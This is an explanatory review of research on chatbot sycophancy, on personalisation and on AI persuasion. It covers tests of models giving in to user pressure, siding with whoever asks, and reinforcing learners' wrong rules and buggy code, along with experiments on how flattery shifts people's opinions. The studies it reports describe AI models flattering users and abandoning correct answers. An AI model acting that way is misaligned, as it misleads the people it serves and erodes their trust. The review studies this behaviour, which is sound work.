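Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. In their account, an adviser's job is to inform, so it uses personal details to make a better diagnosis, while a debating partner has a relationship to maintain, so it uses them to find agreement. This is plausible, but they compared different tasks and did not put the same question to a model in both roles, so something else about debates could explain the result.

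They also ran ten-round debates with one model. Giving the model the user's details did not make it more likely to abandon its position. It did so more often when the user's arguments also drew on personal experience, but adding that experience changed the arguments as well as the amount of personal information, so the stories may have persuaded it as arguments.

Kelley and Riedl found that the descriptions had no significant effect on how any of the nine models assigned blame in disputes from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used. Jain and colleagues had found large increases in sycophancy on such disputes. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave the models no instruction on how to use the descriptions. If so, developers could prevent much of the problem by changing the instruction,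 without deleting the chatbot's stored information about the user.

### When a user's history changes the facts

Kelley and Riedl found that personal details did not systematically make models more likely to abandon correct answers to factual questions. But in *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that some models made many more factual errors when they had a user's history.

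The PFQABench benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half can be answered only with the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers call it "personalization-induced hallucination" when a model answers a question correctly without the history but incorrectly with it.

The researchers tested three small open models with four methods of personalisation. The models answered 9–40% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the combination of model and method. When the researchers removed the history's influence wherever it seemed harmful, accuracy rose to 75–86% in all but one case.

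They did this by changing the model's internal calculations. At each stage of processing, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. If *h*(question) is the list for the question alone and *h*(question, history) is the list with the history included, the effect of the history is:

*v* = *h*(question, history) − *h*(question)

The correction has three steps.

1. The researchers find the stage at which the history most affects the answer.
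2. A small classifier examines the numbers at that stage and estimates *p*, the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer.
3. If *p* is above a chosen threshold, the program subtracts *v*, so that the model continues as if it had never seen the history. If *p* is below the threshold, the program adds *g* × (*p* − 0.5) × *s*.

Here *s* is the direction from the model's typical state on personal questions to its typical state on factual ones, and *g* controls the strength of the adjustment. When *p* is below 0.5, the adjustment is negative and the model relies more on the history.

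With one profile-based method, this raised a Llama model's accuracy on factual questions from 17.2% to 75.2%, while its accuracy on personal questions fell only from 47.2% to 46.4%. A cruder version that used only the subtraction reached 80.8% on factual questions but lowered accuracy on personal questions to 37.6%.

These results show that the problem is partly fixable, but they come from small models far behind current ones. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so for closed models, only the companies that own them, such as OpenAI and Google, could apply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction.

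Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with flattery, because the definition covers every mistake that appears when the history is added, including those that occur because an old conversation confuses the model. In a simulation with even smaller models as pupils, those taught by personalised models were about 10.5% less accurate on average than those taught by ordinary ones. No people took part, so this doesn't show that human learners would be misled to the same extent.

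### Newer models under pressure

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages. To explain the scoring, the paper gives the example of a team lead who wants to accuse a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline but has no evidence of intent. A good reply can acknowledge the team lead's frustration but should not call the delay deliberate.

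Failure rates across the 390 conversations ranged from 26% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. The most common failure was giving in when the user insisted without offering new evidence. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

These rates probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one.

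An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's sycophancy rate from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. But it also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations, the rate at which Gemini failed to respond properly to users' feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%. An instruction asking for both accuracy and warmth cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% without making it colder. The models can therefore resist pressure much better than they usually do, and how often they do depends heavily on the developer's instructions.

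The test did not include stored profiles, so it doesn't show how much these newer models' answers change when they have information about the user. The most recent OpenAI model in the tests of profiles and memory described above was GPT-5.2.

### What counts as a sycophantic answer

Most researchers test models through a developer interface, while the public uses apps, which may add their own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on the developer interface. They gave four chatbots the same Reddit disputes through both the developer interface and the apps, and combined four measures of social sycophancy, such as softening criticism and accepting the user's account of events.

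| Chatbot | Sycophantic responses through the developer interface | Sycophantic responses in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Many published tests may therefore understate how much sycophancy the public encounters, although DeepSeek's result shows that tests can also overstate it. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused the differences.

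Results also depend on the choice of test. Klem and Peters describe two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders, so a company could truthfully advertise either result. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models change factual answers to agree with users, and the least sycophantic on a test of whether they protect users' self-image.

Many of these tests treat Reddit votes as the right answer, but the voters belong to one online community and usually read only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid workers' judgements instead, so Reddit users' tastes are less likely to explain the findings. Klem and Peters also used a measure that doesn't depend on who was right. They described each dispute from both sides and counted how often a model's answers cleared both people of fault. DeepSeek's answers did so for 82% of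 disputes through the developer interface and 43% in its app. This measure can also mislead, because in some disputes neither person has done anything wrong.

Language models usually score the answers, and their scores don't always match people's. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4o matched the majority view of three human readers 81.5% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge did so about 92% of the time. Random scoring errors would matter little in a comparison of thousands of answers, but a judge that scored warmth as agreement would make personalised answers look worse than they were.

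Even perfect scoring would measure only what the model wrote. Cheng and colleagues studied how people respond to it in separate experiments with 2,405 participants.

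## Experiments on learning: accuracy and confidence

The easiest way to tell whether a feed or chatbot has misled someone is to ask them a question with a right answer. Several experiments vary how software chooses what people see while they work on such a question, then check whether they got it right and how sure they were.

### Learning about invented creatures

People new to a subject have no existing opinions about it for personalised content to match. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025), in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, tested whether personalisation could still mislead them. Participants had to learn eight categories of crystal-like "aliens" that differed in six features, including brightness, curvature and the radius of a circle. Each feature was hidden behind a grey box until the participant clicked on it. Each person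 studied 128 aliens, one at a time. The researchers recruited 343 people online and included 200 in the final analysis, according to Dolan (2025) in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*.

For some learners, an algorithm chose which alien came next. The researchers adapted it from a YouTube system that predicts which videos a user will watch. Their version predicted how many boxes a learner would open.

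1. For each feature, the algorithm estimated the probability that this learner would look at it. Every estimate started at 50%.
2. After each alien, it updated the estimate to (times opened + 1) ÷ (aliens seen + 2). Someone who had checked brightness on eight of the first ten aliens would have an estimate of 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.
3. It used these estimates to predict how many boxes the learner would open on each of 32 possible aliens.
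4. It picked the next alien from the 12 with the highest predictions, favouring those nearer the top.

As in engagement ranking, the algorithm aimed for clicks and had no measure of what anyone learned.

A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to open every box. Because this group couldn't skip features, skipping alone might have explained any difference. Another group could skip features and chose which categories to study, without an algorithm. These people looked at the features fairly evenly, covered all the categories and sorted aliens about as well as the control group did.

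Dolan reports that the personalised groups looked at fewer features than either comparison group and narrowed their focus further as they went on, even though the algorithm was designed to get more boxes opened. In the two versions of the task that the researchers concentrate on, 109 of the 120 people with personalised sequences never saw one or more of the eight categories.

Everyone then sorted new aliens into categories and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The personalised groups made more mistakes. Some were unavoidable because the learners had never seen certain categories, but they could have recognised that an alien was unfamiliar and given it one of the labels they hadn't yet encountered. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* reports that they rarely did. They put these aliens into categories they knew, and were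 often more confident about them than about familiar aliens.

An earlier conference paper, *The effects of personalization on category learning* (Bahg, Day and colleagues, 2022), suggests why. It fits a model of attention and memory to the data and concludes that people may assume the features they haven't checked resemble those they have already seen. Suppose a learner habitually checks only brightness, and an alien from an unseen category appears with the same brightness as a familiar category. The learner fills in the other five features from memory, so the alien looks like a good match and the learner sees no reason for doubt.

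The evidence for distorted learning is reasonably good but uneven. The main measure covers both how often people were wrong and which wrong categories they chose. On that measure, the results were about 4 to 30 times as likely if personalisation had distorted learning as if it had made no difference. For the percentage of correct answers, they were only about 1.4 to 10 times as likely. A third version of the task failed because even the control group kept confusing similar categories, and a test in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together was mostly inconclusive. The finding that people were especially confident about the least familiar aliens came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

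Still, these learners had no beliefs about aliens to defend. An algorithm optimized for clicks was enough to give them a distorted picture of a subject they were trying to learn, whereas arguments about filter bubbles usually start with people who already hold an opinion and want to keep it.

### How people word their searches

People can also narrow what they see by how they word their searches. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants that examined how often this happens and whether it affects what people believe.

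First, 768 people gave their views on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and the words they would type into Google to learn more. Most search terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. Terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, so most of the slant seems to have been unintentional.

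To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers assigned search terms at random. People then rated caffeine on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant healthier. Those who had googled "caffeine health benefits" rated it 5.06 on average, those who had googled the risks rated it 3.51, and those who had searched for both rated it 4.43. In a separate check, people saw identical results but believed they came from differently worded searches. Their ratings did not differ, so the results themselves had changed people's minds. In another study, 52% of Dutch students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

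This effect can occur even when the software has no information about the user. Anyone who searches for the risks of caffeine will get pages about risks. Two people with different views can therefore read different evidence even if the search engine treats them identically.

Chatbots had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to questions that leaned one way or the other. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, so the one on caffeine's benefits also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People's beliefs still moved in the direction of the question. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, people shown answers to opposite questions ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes corrected the slant by rewriting the question, turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and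 cons, but the researchers found the same effect when people used it to ask about caffeine.

Getting people to fix the problem themselves was difficult. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. Asking people to imagine the opposite search before they began worked better, reducing the gap between those assigned to search for benefits and those assigned to search for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

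The researchers also tried changing what the software returned. In one study, 751 people either used their own search terms or searched for both the benefits and risks of caffeine. The results predict that two people who started one point apart would end up 0.64 points apart after using their own terms and 0.55 after the balanced search, a modest improvement. In another study, 793 people used a chatbot that answered questions about age and mental ability either narrowly or with several perspectives. On average, people rated how mental abilities change with age at 3.40 after narrow answers and more positively, at 3.98, after broad ones. People found both kinds of answer equally useful and relevant, so companies might be able to broaden their chatbots' answers without annoying users.

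But Leung and Urminsky measured changes in belief without checking them against a correct answer, and a more positive view of ageing isn't necessarily more accurate. They also point out that broadening a search can backfire when much of the extra material is false, as it might be for a search about where Barack Obama was born.

### Finding the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a definite solution to test their mathematical account of how examples drawn from a user's own guess can create false certainty. The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the original puzzle in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the hidden rule by proposing other sets of three. Many suspect "even numbers going up by two" and try 8-10-12, which fits, so they become more confident. But the real rule is just that the numbers increase. They can discover their mistake only by trying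 a set that breaks their own rule.

In the new version, the rule required three even numbers, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 provided the examples. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a set of numbers, stated the rule they suspected and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Everybody started with 2-4-6, so they saw only two new sets. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five versions of the chatbot.

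| Chatbot | How it chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the person's rule, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about numbers, but instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the person's rule, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
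| Default | GPT-5.1's usual behaviour, with no instructions about which numbers to give | 5.9% |

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot. The choice of examples probably mattered more than praise, since the group with the agreeable chatbot did no worse than the default group. A set like 2-8-14 shows that the numbers needn't go up by two, but it still fits "increasing even numbers", so a learner may switch to that rule instead. A random set can disprove several mistaken assumptions at once.

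Confidence moved in the opposite direction from discovery. It rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random examples. The rise with the default chatbot is small. The greater danger is that its users didn't feel the doubt that a fair sample would have caused. About 70% of those who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they were much less likely to end up convinced they had.

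Some of the results are weaker than the headline comparison. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. The rates, 8.4% and 14.1%, differed in the predicted direction, but not significantly. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. The comparison between the default and random groups was exploratory, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

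Dropout also varied, with 16.1% of people in the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random numbers confusing may have been more likely to leave, which would make that group look more successful than it was. But even if 16% of the group had left and all of them would have failed, the success rate would still be about 25%, far above 5.9%. The confidence results are harder to adjust, because nobody knows how those who left would have rated their final guess.

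It's also unclear whether the default chatbot's behaviour was sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to check it, and so offer examples that fit. A person asked to illustrate a rule would probably do the same. The learner is equally misled either way, but the remedy could differ. A developer might only need to tell the chatbot to look for counterexamples, without changing its tendency to please users.

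### Debugging with an agreeable assistant

Programming offers a more realistic test, because people often ask chatbots for help with code and can check whether it works. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each had four planted mistakes, such as unbalanced data or a setting that made the model too simple.

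Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, both running on GPT-4.1. A separate model that had seen the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot in use. The sycophantic chatbot was told to support the student's beliefs, while the other had no special instructions and tended to correct them. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10–15 minutes to fix it.

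The researchers scored each repaired program on data it had not seen. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired version's. With the sycophantic one, they closed only 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They followed unhelpful advice in about 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and in 3% with the other.

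Students also rated 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The chatbots made no significant difference to how many statements students judged correctly. But when the researchers accounted for confidence, students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, because they ended up surer of wrong answers or less sure of right ones.

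These students could run their code and see its scores, yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. A beginner who sees a poor score may not know whether the advice, the data or their own mistake caused it. An expert, or a student with more than 15 minutes, might do better.

Ordinary users would probably gain less from a less sycophantic chatbot than the large difference in repair scores suggests. The better chatbot in this study received a list of the user's misconceptions from a model that had seen the answers, which few chatbots get. The study was also small, and students' results varied widely. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". Users who don't reveal their theory give a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with, just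 as a neutral search term gives a search engine less to match.

### From puzzles to news and health

These tasks are useful because the researchers know the right answer and control almost everything participants see. They show that a biased selection of genuine examples can mislead people even when nobody has a political side to defend. They cannot measure how often this happens with news or medical advice, where people can ask a friend, consult a doctor or see another source. The number puzzle took the typical participant 5.4 minutes, while someone may use the same feed or chatbot for years. Repeated exposure could make the harm worse, but it also gives people more time to come across contrary evidence.

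Prior beliefs also complicate the comparison. Batista and Griffiths note that a political conviction may be harder to change than a guess about numbers. But they suggest that chatbots may be more agreeable about politics, because developers train them heavily to avoid offence. AI advice can also improve accuracy, as it has in some economic tasks, so results from a puzzle designed to exploit narrow examples don't describe every use of a chatbot.

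*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports five studies in which people searched online to check published news stories. In the first, searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to judge a false or misleading story to be true, and 7.2 points more likely to judge a true story to be true. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe the news in general, with only a slightly larger effect for true stories.

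*Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* found that online searches reduced belief in misinformation on average. In one experiment, the researchers told some people to look for support for what they were already inclined to think. Belief fell most among those who were inclined to believe the misinformation and searched for support for it. A biased search can therefore still correct someone's beliefs if most of the results are accurate. But searching also worsened people's feelings towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the ethnic Korean minority in Japan, even as their factual beliefs became more accurate.

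## Experiments on opinions, conduct and decisions

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no right answer because they depend partly on a person's values, such as whether to apologise to a sister, support gun control or put $100 into shares. Researchers can still compare what people think and choose after talking to different chatbots, or to none. Experiments on quarrels and politics have found that flattering chatbots make people surer of themselves. In the broadest experiment on decisions, a chatbot that favoured each person's leaning still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what the researchers compared the chatbots with.

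### Quarrels and apologies

After finding that chatbots often side with people whom Reddit users have condemned, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how such support affects the person asking. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four, but participants didn't know this. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

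| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, flattering vs critical replies | Willingness to make amends, flattering vs critical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

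The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are closest to everyday use. People know far more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less. Still, one conversation reduced willingness to make amends by a tenth, which is a noticeable effect.

The messages people wrote showed the same pattern. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Writing a message is closer to real conduct than giving a rating, although apologising in writing for an experiment is much easier than apologising in person.

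Making the replies warmer or more machine-like didn't change how much they swayed people. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't change this either, even though they trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them. A "written by AI" label is therefore unlikely to offer much protection. The flattering replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

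People rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the model 6–9% more. They were also 13% more willing to go back to it with similar questions.

Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and a critical chatbot could have led them to make an apology they didn't owe. The experiment shows that the chatbot's verdict changed how people saw themselves, but it can't show which group judged its own behaviour more accurately.

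### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one chatbot to validate the person's views, told another to question them and left a third unmodified, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

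*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The unmodified model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation on subjects where many people have held a view for years.

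In the third experiment, the researchers separated the two parts of flattery, supportive facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the user, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the flattering one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but there was no such difference without facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the mathematical result that a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to report, and it suggests that developers could remove much of the harm while keeping a friendly tone.

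People in these experiments saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After flattering conversations, they also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy relative to other people's. If users judge a source's fairness by whether it agrees with them, they will be worst at noticing bias in their own favour. Researchers separately test hostility towards political opponents, which doesn't necessarily increase when opinions become more extreme.

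### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of their 1,500 participants ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. One was how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Others involved estimating a tax bill, investing money for a year, or rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Many of the choices affected what participants earned. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study so they could not pick tasks likely to produce a particular result.

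Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose immediately, talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices normally vary.

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned towards a higher number chose one that was 0.113 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have. People who had leaned towards a lower number went 0.103 higher. The change in the gap was therefore:

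−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

This closed about a fifth of the gap, despite the slant in the chatbot's arguments. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change within a task was often too small to distinguish from chance. In the only task with even weak statistical evidence of a wider gap, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

Most of the researchers surveyed predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The survey asked them about sycophancy just before they made their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic. For three yes-or-no tasks, it also asked about people's certainty instead of their choices. Measured that way, the gap narrowed by 0.134 standard deviations, which is a smaller effect but still the opposite of what most of the researchers expected.

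In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than they were without a chatbot. People converged more after conversations in which the chatbot stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the correct one. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people learned something useful despite the slant. People also became more confident in all kinds of task, including those with no correct answer, where nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

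The more sycophantic chatbot had instructions to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". About 77% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. The gap after these conversations was only 0.033 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

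Convergence isn't always an improvement. A generous person and a thrifty one may both be right to send a stranger different amounts, and if both move towards the chatbot's suggestion, each may give up some of their own judgement. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the advice helped, but it applies only to tasks with a correct answer. Most of the tasks were unfamiliar and had little to do with anyone's politics or self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may do more damage where people's identities are involved.

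### What each comparison can show

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, the reported difference and percentage imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated themselves without talking to either. The flattering chatbot could therefore account for all of the difference or none of it.

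Rathje and colleagues can, because their control group discussed pets. Conlon and Schwardmann can because some of their participants had no conversation at all.

| Comparison | What it tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and critical chatbots | Whether the chatbot's verdict matters | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends after flattery (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Flattering chatbot and chat about pets | Whether deliberate flattery changes political views | Views became slightly more extreme and more certain (Rathje and colleagues) |
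| Ordinary chatbot and chat about pets | Whether normal chatbots make political views more extreme | No significant increase (Rathje and colleagues) |
| Ordinary chatbot and no chatbot | Whether normal advice drives choices apart | Choices moved closer together (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
| More sycophantic chatbot and no chatbot | Whether extra flattery drives choices apart | No significant change (Conlon and Schwardmann) |

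The findings conflict less than they appear to. Two experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with a control group. Neither found that the chatbot made people more extreme, but both found that more flattery led to worse results than less.

The most useful comparison for a flattering chatbot depends on what it replaces. For someone who would otherwise decide alone, the 
comparison should be with no chatbot. For someone who would otherwise have asked a candid friend, a critical chatbot is a better stand-in, because people approve of a questioner's actions much less often than chatbots do. A flattering chatbot could do no harm compared with no chatbot and still leave this person worse off than the friend would have. A developer choosing between a blunt version and a flattering one also needs a direct comparison of the two.

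The subject also matters, because Conlon and Schwardmann's theory that users can subtract the flattery and learn from what remains works best when the chatbot has useful information of its own. A chatbot can tell most people something new about calculating tax, but many Americans already know the main arguments about gun control. The chatbot has very little information about a private quarrel because it gets only the user's side.

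### How flattering are the chatbots people use?

An experiment with a mildly flattering chatbot would be misleading if the chatbots people normally use were much more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent their experiment's 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

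Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But 73.5% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to flatter. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

This is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot was typical, at least in its opening reply to questions about economic decisions. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because when Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user keep pressing for an answer, nearly all the failures they recorded came after the first reply. The check also doesn't show how chatbots behave in personal disputes. Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering chatbot they used for real conflicts endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

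### Do people want to be flattered?

Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues preferred flattering chatbots to critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann instead tested whether people wanted more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already provides.

People did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, although the evidence for that difference was weak. The choice of model mattered more to them. They rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose it for future use. People were most interested in consulting a chatbot about complex problems and problems with a correct answer, where they were most likely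 to learn something from it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions and with none. Under the "objective" instructions, the model had to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The softly sycophantic instructions were to support the user and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic ones were to agree even at the expense of the facts.

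Before involving any people, they ran all four versions through standard tests.

| Test | Objective | No instructions | Softly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers after a user pressed for a wrong one | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
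| Took the side of whoever was asking, for both sides of the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

The instructions barely changed the model's accuracy when users didn't push back, but they greatly changed how often it kept a correct answer when they did. Even without instructions, the model was fairly sycophantic. On one set of questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and the 50% expected of a neutral model.

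Next, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about proposals for stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. People also found the objective version less respectful. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions, which may mean that ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want.

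People's opinions shifted in 36–39% of discussions, whichever of the four versions they used. Their confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the version without instructions. The objective version may therefore have prompted some useful doubt, but the evidence for an overall difference in confidence between versions was borderline once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

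In another experiment, 198 people wrote emails complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and about a noisy neighbour, then revised them with feedback from one of the versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, while the others added 7–9. The emails improved slightly in every group, and their final quality didn't differ significantly. The tasks were easy, so honest criticism may have had little to correct. Bo and colleagues found that students with faulty computer programs did much worse when they used a sycophantic assistant.

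Naveed and Fain call their main result an "accuracy–approval gap", but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so it does not show participants choosing a false answer over a correct one. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it expressed its criticism. Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructions asking for both accuracy and warmth made a model much less sycophantic without making it colder. Testing a chatbot with such instructions on real users would help show whether people object to correction itself or only to blunt correction.

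### How much does personal information add to persuasion?

The largest test so far suggests that having detailed information about a person makes a chatbot only slightly better at changing that person's mind, though many fears about chatbots assume a much larger advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

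The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons. They trained others on conversations that came with these details and nine further facts, such as age and political party. For a third group of models, they trained a separate program to use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

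Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence had a much larger effect. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Talking to GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of these conversations remained.

Results from smaller studies are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a review first posted in 2024, describes one in which messages adapted to people's personalities were generally more persuasive than generic ones. But the review also finds that a strong generic message often works nearly as well. Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their study was larger and covered several methods, though none of their models could draw on months of a person's private conversations.

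The experiment also tests only one use of personal information, which is to choose better arguments for a position the researchers assigned. A sycophantic chatbot uses the same information to decide which position to defend. Personal details could therefore do little to make a chatbot more persuasive but still strongly affect whether a person ever hears the other side.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

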